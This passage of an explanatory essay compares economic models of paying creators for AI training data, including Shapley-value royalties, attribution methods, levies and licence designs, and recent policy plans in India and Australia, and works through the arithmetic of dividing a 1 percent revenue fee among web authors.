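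The last two rows show the rule Gans prefers. The developer may train on everything, and creators can claim their lost profits afterwards if the harm exceeds a set threshold. In the table the threshold is zero, so every creator recovers the full loss. Creators then make works as good as they would under copyright, and the developer can still use them. Gans compares copyright to banning pollution and this rule to taxing it.

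Gans's rule also avoids the circular argument about lost licence fees, because it compensates creators for lost sales. Its weak point is that somebody has to work out how many sales each creator lost because of training. Economists can't agree even on how much ChatGPT reduced the number of questions posted on Stack Overflow. Gans accepts that calculating damages has a cost, but sets it at zero in the model.

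The main comparison depends heavily on the assumption that copyright leads to no training at all. Gans's April 2024 draft also considers "small" models, which rely on a limited set of works with known owners. His main example is retrieval. In this case the creator and the AI developer can negotiate, and they agree on the same use of the work with or without copyright. Copyright strengthens the creator's bargaining position and so raises the payment, which leads the creator to invest more in the work. In Gans's economic model, this always makes society better off than free use. The April draft therefore supports copyright for a chatbot that fetches a particular newspaper's articles, even if free use is the better rule for training on billions of pages.

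### Old text and new text

Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Generative AI and Copyright*, add time to the problem with a two-period model. The regulator sets a fee that the developer must pay for each work it trains on, where zero means free use. Creators, who differ in skill, then choose whether to make a work themselves, make it with AI, or make nothing. In the second period, the developer improves its AI model with leftover old works and good human works from the first period. Competition keeps the developer's profits at zero, so creators who use AI benefit from any savings.

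In the model, if there is plenty of unused old text, free use gives the best AI and the highest total benefit. It also gives creators the highest income, because many of them are the developer's customers and gain more from a better, cheaper tool than they would from fees.

The result can change when the old text runs out, because AI then reduces the supply of the human work it needs. With Yang and Zhang's example values, half of all creators would make works themselves if there were no AI. When a free AI tool reaches a quality of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, only the most skilled 26 percent still do, and at 0.8 only 7 percent do. If the developer pays a training fee for every good human work, equal to a sixth of what such a work earns from its readers, that share rises to 24 percent.

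A very high fee doesn't help, because the developer stops buying and creators earn no more from training than they would under free use. In the numerical examples, a moderate fee works best when text is scarce. The best fee also depends on how much copyright protection AI-made works get. Strong protection draws more creators away from human work, which makes a fee more useful. The case for free use is stronger where AI-made works get little protection, as in the United States.

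Yang and Zhang place language models in the scarce category. That may be premature for English, since even the training set for Alibaba's Qwen3 was only about an eighth the size of Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock. But Norwegian text is already scarce, and so is text about very recent events. Their model is therefore a reason to set different rules for old English pages and new reporting, instead of one rule for the whole web.

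### Why strong rights might also fail

In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue that free use and strong property rights both give creators too little reason to do good work. They set aside the cost of negotiating, so their objection to strong rights applies even if every creator can easily sell a licence.

In their model, each work is an imperfect attempt at the best answer to a user's question, and more effort makes it more accurate. Works also share a common error, such as a fashion or a prejudice, which affects conventional creators more than original ones. The developer combines all the works into its own answer and earns more as that answer becomes more precise. Under free use, the developer pays nothing, so nobody makes any effort. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that creators have no other income.

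Under strong rights, creators supply too little effort because there is only one buyer, the AI developer. Suppose each unit of an original creator's effort adds 1 to the value of the AI, and h units cost the creator h²/2. The best amount for society is one unit, where a little more effort would cost as much as it adds. The creator supplies as many units as the price per unit, so half a unit at a price of 0.5 and one unit at a price of 1. The developer would make no profit at a price of 1, because it would pay the full value of the effort. Its profit is largest at a price of 0.5, where it pays 0.25 for effort worth 0.5. It therefore offers 0.5 and gets half the effort that would be best for society.

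Conventional creators come closer to the effort that would be best for society. Their works repeat one another, so the first few are worth a lot and later ones very little. If the developer cut their effort in half, it would lose some of the valuable early work, so it cuts less. In a market with a very large number of identical conventional creators, they supply about 79 percent of the ideal effort, compared with 50 percent for original creators. Dai and colleagues call this gap the originality penalty. The name is slightly misleading, because the gap is in effort and original creators don't necessarily get a lower price.

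Their second result is that AI may stop improving in the long run. As AI improves, conventional creators rely on it more, and their works come to share its errors. Each new conventional work then improves the AI less, so the developer offers less for it. Original creators, who often have better-paid alternatives, may leave. If they all do, the AI reaches a ceiling that no amount of conventional work can raise. With every constant in their formula set to 1, the ceiling is 0.62, compared with 1 if creators didn't copy the AI's errors. Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision, since a good model spoils its own future training data. It differs from model collapse because the developer keeps buying new work from people.

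The curse depends on the developer paying everyone the same price. Dai and colleagues assume this because originality is hard to check when buying text in bulk, and they acknowledge that original creators wouldn't leave if the developer could pay them more. Real developers do pay different prices, at least to large suppliers. They also compete with other buyers, and even OpenAI has only about a third of the known deals. The prediction that works will become more similar is more realistic, since AI-written websites already resemble one another more than other sites do.

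As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an organisation that bargains on behalf of all creators, much as ASCAP does for American songwriters. Negotiating as a single seller would give creators more bargaining power against a single buyer. The organisation would collect a fixed sum plus an amount that rises with creators' effort, then pay creators according to what their work adds for society, so that original work earns more. In their calculation, they assume that the organisation can observe every creator's effort and always acts in creators' interests. They describe the scheme as a benchmark rather than a finished policy.

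### Payment can speed up displacement

Another model suggests that paying creators for training may help them financially but take away their audience. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, similar to the stock-photo site Shutterstock, that sells both creators' works and images from an AI trained on them. If the platform doesn't pay for training, creators earn money only from sales, so it has to price their works low enough to sell, or they will leave and take their training data with them. If it shares its AI revenue with them, they will stay even if nobody buys their works, so it can raise the price of those works to push customers towards the AI.

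Suppose, for example, that two creators' works have qualities of 0.5 and 0.6, the AI would have a quality of 0.05 without those works, and the weaker creator could barely afford to stay on the platform before AI arrived. Without payment for training, 22.5 percent of customers buy from the weaker creator, 32.5 percent buy from the stronger one and 45 percent use the AI. With payment, everybody uses the AI, although its quality and price are the same. The weaker creator earns nearly five times as much as without payment, and the stronger one more than three times as much. Customers are worse off because the platform now charges all of them the full amount that the AI's images are worth to them.

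This outcome should suit creators who mainly want an income, but not those who want people to see their work. The result doesn't apply well to the open web, because a blogger who takes down her site can't remove the copies developers already hold. Developers therefore have little reason to protect her audience, even when they pay her nothing.

### Asking whether an output needed the work

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes that a model's output should infringe a work if the model could not have produced that output without the work in its training data. Under copyright law, infringement depends on whether a new work is substantially similar to an old one, which leaves out a model that imitates an author's style without copying a sentence.

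One model represents works as points in space. In a simple version, an AI can produce anything that lies between existing works, and an output infringes a work if the AI could not have produced it without that work. If four works sit on a line at 1, 2, 3 and 9, the AI can produce anything from 1 to 9. Without the work at 9 it could only reach 3, so every output above 3 infringes the work at 9. Similarly, outputs below 2 infringe the work at 1. Only outputs between 2 and 3 infringe nothing. If somebody adds a work at 8, everything from 2 to 8 becomes free to produce, because the AI could still produce it if any one work were removed.

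If very unusual works are rare enough, nearly every output eventually becomes free of claims as the collection grows, but if they keep appearing, some outputs may always depend on a single work. Liang and Lu point out that film revenues and citations of academic papers follow the second pattern, with a few enormous successes. However, those figures measure popularity, and a popular work isn't necessarily unusual.

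This criterion would give most web writers no claim, since other pages contain the same information. It would favour whoever wrote the only page on how to repair a discontinued water pump, but copyright doesn't protect the facts on that page. It could also excuse close copying if the model could have learned to produce the same text from other works. And because it tests the removal of one work at a time, ten thousand recipe writers might each have no claim, even if the model could not write recipes without their combined work. Applying it exactly would mean retraining the model without each disputed work, which no court could order routinely.

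### Which assumptions have numbers behind them

The models reach different conclusions mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether people can negotiate, how much AI replaces original works, how creators respond to money, and how much unused text remains. Researchers have measured some of these factors far better than others.

The evidence is strongest on the value of additional text. Experiments on small models and the scaling law both indicate that one page, or even one publisher's text, usually makes little difference to a model in a language with plenty of text. This supports Gans's view that a developer can't price works one by one. It also counts against Liang and Lu's idea of a rare, essential work, at least for ordinary subjects in English.

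A publisher's ability to negotiate depends on its size. Large publishers sign contracts every month, so copyright doesn't stop all licensing. But Gans's assumption is close to the truth for millions of small sites.

The loss of readers is harder to estimate. The best estimate, a 38 percent drop in clicks on ordinary search results, is for AI Overviews, most of which Google could write through retrieval. Using 0.38 as ρ in Gans's formula would therefore combine the effects of retrieval and training. There is no comparably good estimate of the loss from training alone.

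The biggest uncertainty is how much more, or how much better, people would write if developers paid them. Yang and Zhang cite historical studies in which copyright led to more creative work by raising authors' pay, and others in which it reduced readers' access and made reuse harder. Those authors wrote for money, but many people who write for the web don't, and a fee might not motivate a volunteer who misses having readers. Dai and colleagues conclude that free use leads to no effort at all, which is clearly too strong for people who don't write for money.

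The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) tries to calculate the best licence fee from estimates of several quantities, including the change in the flow of new works after AI, the cost of opting in or out, and the cost of running a licensing system. The resulting fee can be no more reliable than the estimate of how creators will respond.

### When developers' own text is copied

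AI developers argue for free training on web content but object when others train on their models' text. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, including through distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one. Yet the arguments for free training also apply to a chatbot's answers. The answers are nonrival, meaning a competitor can learn from them without using them up, and a ban makes it harder for small firms to enter the market. If those reasons justify free training on a gardener's website, they seem to justify it for ChatGPT's gardening advice too.

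Developers can point to real differences between distilling a chatbot's answers and training on web pages. Customers accept terms before they use a chatbot, while most people who open a web page agree to nothing. This justifies holding customers to those terms, but not a third party that finds the answers after a customer has posted them online. Distillation also targets one company and can produce a direct competitor, whereas any one website contributes very little to a model.

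Some of the differences favour the website owner. A company that buys millions of answers through a paid service pays the developer for each one, while a crawler usually gives the site nothing. The gardener holds copyright in her page as soon as she writes it, but US courts and the Copyright Office have refused copyright to AI-generated works.

The best defence of the developers' position is that copying by a competitor destroys the incentive to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Writers and publishers make the same reasonable argument about their own work. A developer that relies on it accepts that training on someone's text can do harm by creating a substitute, even when the original is left untouched. The developer can still argue that its own loss is larger or easier to prove, but the dispute is then about the size of the harm rather than whether learning from public text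 is always free.

This gives some developers a reason to support stricter rules. A developer that loses $2 billion a year in profit to rivals trained on its models' answers would gain from a law that ended the practice, even if the same law made it pay $1 billion a year for web text. It would gain more from a law that protected only its models' answers, so it may support the broader law only if it can't get the narrower one.

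## If developers paid, who would receive the money?

A parliament could set the total with a simple rule, such as requiring every AI developer to pay 1 percent of its revenue for training on web pages. Dividing the money would be much harder, because somebody would have to decide how much each page contributed and then find its owner.

### Why the total is the easy part

A working payment system needs a way to measure use and a way to identify owners, and music streaming has both. Spotify pools its income and pays for each track according to the track's share of all plays, as Deng, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Computational Copyright* (2023). Plays are easy to count, and labels and publishers claim the money for their tracks. AI training has no equivalent of a play, and nobody can find the owners of many web pages.

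Copying makes it even harder to decide who should be paid. If thirty sites repost a newspaper's story and developers pay per page, thirty payments go to the reposters and one to the newspaper. For a platform such as Reddit, the law would also have to specify whether to pay the users, who own most of their posts, or the platform, which has a licence to use them and is much easier to pay.

Even with a perfect list of owners, the collector would need a rule for dividing the money. A single page adds too little value to measure, and the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre, thinks it may be impossible to determine an input's value at the training stage. The collector also has to decide what to do with money nobody claims. If it divides this among registered members, money owed to bloggers goes to publishers with legal departments.

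### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is a standard rule in economics for dividing a joint gain. Each owner's share is the average value they add when the owners join a project one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining.

Suppose Ana writes recipes, Ben copies all of them, and Carla writes about food allergies. A cooking chatbot would earn $60,000 if trained only on the recipes, whether they came from Ana, Ben or both. It would earn $10,000 if trained only on Carla's pages, and $100,000 if trained on both the recipes and her pages. The table shows what each person adds, in thousands of dollars.

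| Order of joining | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Ana, Carla, Ben | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Ben, Ana, Carla | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Ben, Carla, Ana | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Carla, Ana, Ben | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Carla, Ben, Ana | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| **Average** | **35** | **35** | **30** |

A simpler rule would pay each owner what the chatbot would lose without that owner's pages. Carla would get $40,000, but Ana and Ben would get nothing, because either one's pages can replace the other's. The Shapley value pays all three owners, and the payments add up to exactly the $100,000 available.

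The rule also pays Ben as much as Ana, because it measures how useful a text is to the model regardless of who wrote it. Without him, she would have received $75,000. Ana could win some of the money back by registering her recipes again under another name. Three identical sets would then earn $22,500 each, and she would own two. Ben could do the same, so a collector would have to identify the original and remove the copies before calculating payments.

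### A royalty for every output

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a four-step scheme that applies the Shapley value to each of a model's outputs.

1. A user pays for an output, x, such as a picture or a paragraph.
2. The developer trains other versions of the model, each on a different combination, S, of the owners' data.
3. It calculates how likely each version would have been to produce x. The value of a combination is v(S) = log(p_S(x) / p_0(x)), where p_S(x) is that version's probability of producing x and p_0(x) is the probability for a model trained only on public domain data. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the probability adds 1.
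4. It works out the owners' Shapley values, replaces negative ones with zero, and divides the royalty in proportion. The developer keeps an agreed part of the user's payment to cover its own costs.

To test this on text, they trained a model with 410 million parameters on general web pages and then on combinations of five more specialised collections. When the output was a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value, and a collection of full medical papers also scored well. Wikipedia contributed little, and the proceedings of the European Parliament, much of which are not in English, had a negative value. In similar tests with pictures, most of the credit went to the painter whose style the picture resembled.

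If a picture had nothing to do with any of the owners, the scheme gave them nearly equal shares. Wang and colleagues consider this a good result because it favours nobody. But the shares always total 100 percent, so the owners would still divide the whole royalty for a picture that none of them contributed much to. The developer could avoid this by paying a smaller royalty when the owners' combined contribution is small.

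The number of versions doubles with each additional owner. Five owners require 32 combinations and twenty require more than a million. Training a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch on each of the 32 would cost about $200 million, if a full run costs $12.6 million and the average combination contains half the data. Wang and colleagues suggest ways to lower the cost, such as calculating royalties for a small sample of outputs or estimating the values during the original training run. But they think the scheme works best for a handful of owners, because a very small source would earn a tiny share that might be mostly random. Those few owners are probably large enough to negotiate a contract without the scheme.

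### Tracing an output to its sources

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how an output would change if a given text had counted slightly more in training. The exact calculation uses a table with a row and a column for every parameter, or 10^22 entries for a model with 100 billion parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. Calculating the effect of each training page separately also takes about as much computing as the original training run, and comparing the pages with an output adds to that.

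In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) notes that researchers still dispute whether influence functions measure a text's importance in large models. Researchers also have to choose which ability to measure, since a page that improves a model's grammar may not improve its factual accuracy.

The results for music are more encouraging. Deng and colleagues found that a fast approximation agreed reasonably well with retraining. They also tested whether a generated song's resemblance to an existing one, which lawyers often use as evidence of copying, was a good guide to influence. Resemblance identified the few most influential songs but missed most of the others. A royalty based on it would therefore leave out many musicians whose work had improved the model.

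Attribution is less advanced for text. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) calls the problem "still largely unsolved". Software can sometimes match a fact to the page that reported it, but it can't trace an author's style in the same way. Outsiders also can't check the results for commercial models, because the training data is secret.

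Owners would also change their behaviour once money depended on the measurement. Wang and colleagues assume that owners are honest, but admit that someone could pad a collection with other people's pictures or AI-generated ones. Counting pages takes less work than measuring influence and is even easier to cheat. Shutterstock's fund pays contributors in proportion to how much work they supply, and Chaimanowong warns that this encourages people to submit AI-made filler if the platform can't detect it.

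In *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.’*, Malone and Pasquale (2026) propose that auditors check only which sources a developer used, and that the owners and the developer negotiate the price. This would be far more practical than tracing outputs to their sources, but it leaves open how a collecting body would divide one fee among a million sites.

### Who pays, who collects and who is left out

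Legal designs differ mainly in how much they leave to negotiation.

| Design | Who pays, and on what basis | Who collects | Who gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Developers that sign up; a negotiated fee | A society of rights holders | Non-members |
| Statutory licence, as proposed in India | Developers with commercial products; a share of worldwide revenue | A central body | Owners of unregistered works |
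| Levy | AI providers; most simply, a share of revenue | A public body | Owners nobody can identify |
| Learnright, a new right to license training | Developers that use protected works; a market price | A clearing house or brokers | Creators who don't opt in |
| Contingent licence, a fallback for sites likely to withdraw | Developers that use those sites; roughly what it costs to keep them open | A public body or a society | Stable sites |
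| Public funding | Taxpayers, or AI companies through a tax | The tax authority | Anyone the funding body doesn't choose |

A voluntary society such as the Internet Licensing Collective can license only its members' work. An extended collective licence also covers non-members unless they opt out. This gives developers permission to use pages by unknown authors, but it doesn't help anyone pay those authors.

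A tax authority can collect a levy using only a company's accounts, without establishing whose work the company used. The difficult questions arise when the money is distributed. Pasquale and Sun (2024) propose a levy on AI providers for the benefit of copyright owners whose work the providers use without a licence. An owner would therefore still have to show that a developer had used the work.

In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) favour a new exclusive right, called learnright, over a levy or a compulsory licence. Copyright has always allowed people to learn from a work without paying, but under learnright an AI company would need a licence to train on it. Malone and Pasquale would enforce this with audits, rewards for whistleblowers and penalties well above the licence fee. Fair use currently limits all the main rights in US copyright law, so Congress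 would also have to make clear that fair use doesn't excuse training without a learnright licence.

Pasquale and colleagues expect the market to produce reasonable prices because AI can learn from so many sources. But with so many to choose from, a developer could refuse most of them, so the learnright of an ordinary recipe site would be worth almost nothing.

### Plans in India and Australia

India has the most detailed government plan. In December 2025 a committee led by its industry department proposed a mandatory licence for AI training on any copyrighted work that a developer has lawfully accessed. Owners couldn't opt out, and only those who registered their works would receive royalties (Open Future, *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”*, 2025). Developers would start paying once they commercialised their models, and would owe a fixed share of their worldwide gross revenue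 (European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency, *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing*, 2025). A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it (Storyboard18, *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6*, 2026). The plan also includes royalties for past use (BananaIP, *Use of copyright works for AI in India*).

A new central body called CRCAT would collect the money and pass it on through copyright societies, which few bloggers belong to. Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) warns that the royalties may never reach creators, and cites an Indian labour welfare fund that had not paid out ₹5,200 crore (52 billion rupees) of the money it collected.

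The plan remains a proposal. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI while their case continues. The judge provisionally found that training on them was fair dealing, India's counterpart to fair use, and wrote that needing licences from many sources would make language models "economically unviable" (Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). A single mandatory licence would avoid that problem. But if the court's final judgment is also that training is legal without payment, the government would have to change the law to make developers pay.

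*Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, October 2026) reported that the committee had gone quiet. The overdue paper covers copyright in AI output, according to *DPIIT Panel To Release Second Working Paper on AI, Copyrights* (Deccan Chronicle), so publishing it wouldn't settle the question of the licence.

Australia ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. In July 2026, AI companies were promoting a fund for creatives while Anthropic sought a legal way to train its models there (So, 2026, in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*). By October, ministers were reportedly considering protecting developers from copyright claims if they paid into a pool or signed a set number of licensing deals. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups objected in a letter that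 this would let companies take works without permission and would destroy the voluntary licensing market.

A developer with a quota of deals to fill would choose owners that are cheap to deal with or have large collections, so a blogger would have almost no chance of a contract. A pool could pay bloggers, but only if the collector found them. According to the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), the government was also considering statutory and extended collective licences but had published no draft law by 2 November. A parliamentary committee has since backed payment for creators, though Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, thinks the hard question remains unanswered.

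### One percent of a large developer's revenue

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. One percent of that is $500 million, which the table divides equally among different groups. The numbers of authors, specialist sites and reporters are assumptions.

| Who shares the $500 million | Number | Each receives per year |
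|---|---|---|
| Every page in Google's index | 250 billion | 0.2 cents |
| Every author | 100 million | $5 |
| Every domain in Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl | 34.2 million | $14.62 |
| Authors who register | 1 million | $500 |
| Specialist sites likely to close or withdraw | 50,000 | $10,000 |
| Newly hired reporters | 5,000 | $100,000 |

These figures exclude the cost of running the scheme. If finding and paying each domain's owner cost $10, $4.62 per domain would remain.

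Such payments are tiny for writers but large compared with the value the text adds to a model. If OpenAI trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3, $500 million would come to $33 per million tokens, about 40 times the break-even price. At that rate, a 2,000-word blog post would earn 9 cents a year and a 70,000-word novel $3.11.

Large publishers could lose money if every token earned the same rate. News Corp would receive about $333,000 a year for an assumed 10 billion tokens, compared with the roughly $50 million that OpenAI reportedly pays it. The OpenAI contract also covers uses other than training, but the gap explains why a large publisher would want to opt out of a common scheme, which India's plan wouldn't allow.

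*AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers* (Slater, 2025) reaches a similar result for images. Stability AI was worth about $1 billion when its image model became famous, and the model was trained on over 2 billion images. Dividing the company's entire value among those images would have produced a one-time payment of about 50 cents each. Slater, who worked on public policy at Google until 2022, expects media companies and large platforms to gain most from licensing, because they control the rights to so much material.

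A payment of $14.62 would hardly change anyone's decision to write. If a site earns one cent in advertising per visit, that amount replaces the income from four visits a day for a year. But some domain names cost only about $10 a year, so paying every domain the same $14.62 might lead people to register empty sites for profit.

If ten developers of OpenAI's size each paid 1 percent, a domain would receive $146 a year. This could cover a small site's hosting and might persuade an owner to keep an old site online, but it would still not be enough to pay anyone to write a new one.

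Law professor Fagan (2026) suggests distributing part of the money by lottery. Weighted draws would cost less to run than millions of tiny payments, and many people already post on YouTube knowing that only a few will earn much. If the whole $500 million went into prizes of $10,000, each of the 34.2 million domains would have a 1 in 684 chance of winning each year. A newsroom couldn't rely on those odds to hire staff, though a hobbyist might like them. Fagan would limit the draw to verified creators whose work is at risk, which would improve the odds considerably.

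### Paying only for scarce or new work

The sums in the last two rows of the table could change a recipient's decision because they go to so few people. *When Fair Use Fails* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, proposes a similarly narrow contingent licence. It would apply only when the content is demonstrably valuable for training, the producer is likely to withdraw it unless paid, and the two sides can't reach a deal because bargaining costs too much or is too one-sided. Producers could always opt out and negotiate for themselves.

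Fagan sets out nearly the same test and applies it to two examples. Gearspace, a forum for sound engineers, might qualify because it holds years of technical advice and has few other sources of income. The New York Times would not, because it has subscribers and lawyers and blocks crawlers to get a better price. The fee would roughly cover a site's hosting, moderation and basic staff. Fagan opposes paying everyone, partly because some open sites might put up barriers to qualify.

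The narrow version creates some of the same temptation, because Fagan wants the licensing body to look for observable signs of risk, such as new access restrictions or failed negotiations, and a site can produce both on purpose. A site would also struggle to meet the requirement of demonstrable value, since removing one site from the training data rarely changes a model's general test scores. Gearspace might meet it if the body tested the model on sound engineering, but paying for the site's servers wouldn't make engineers post there.

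Chaimanowong's model offers another way to find scarce work. Each item on a platform earns an amount proportional to (p/q)^α, where p is the audience for that kind of work, q is the amount of it available, and α is between 0 and 1. If α is one half, an item on a subject with four times as much audience per item earns twice as much. In the model, AI produces a lot of work on some subjects and little on others. The platform can observe earnings without knowing whether a person or a machine made each item. A suitable bonus for some creators then leads people to produce more valuable work. No single platform can observe what every page on the open web earns, so the idea is easier to apply on a site like YouTube.

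Paying for all new pages would be a poor substitute, because AI can produce them at almost no cost. A fund that hired reporters or commissioned reference works would at least be paying for specific work. Slater recommends direct public support for the arts, which a government could finance with a tax on AI companies. He argues that licensing wouldn't protect creators' jobs, because a company can replace an illustrator just as easily with a model trained on licensed pictures.

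Public funding also has drawbacks. Officials could favour friendly newspapers, and a new government could cancel the budget. A public fund would not help writers who want to be paid for past use, or those who mainly want credit. But it could require everything it paid for to carry an open licence. Readers and every AI developer could then use the work, and nobody would have to calculate how much a model had learned from it.
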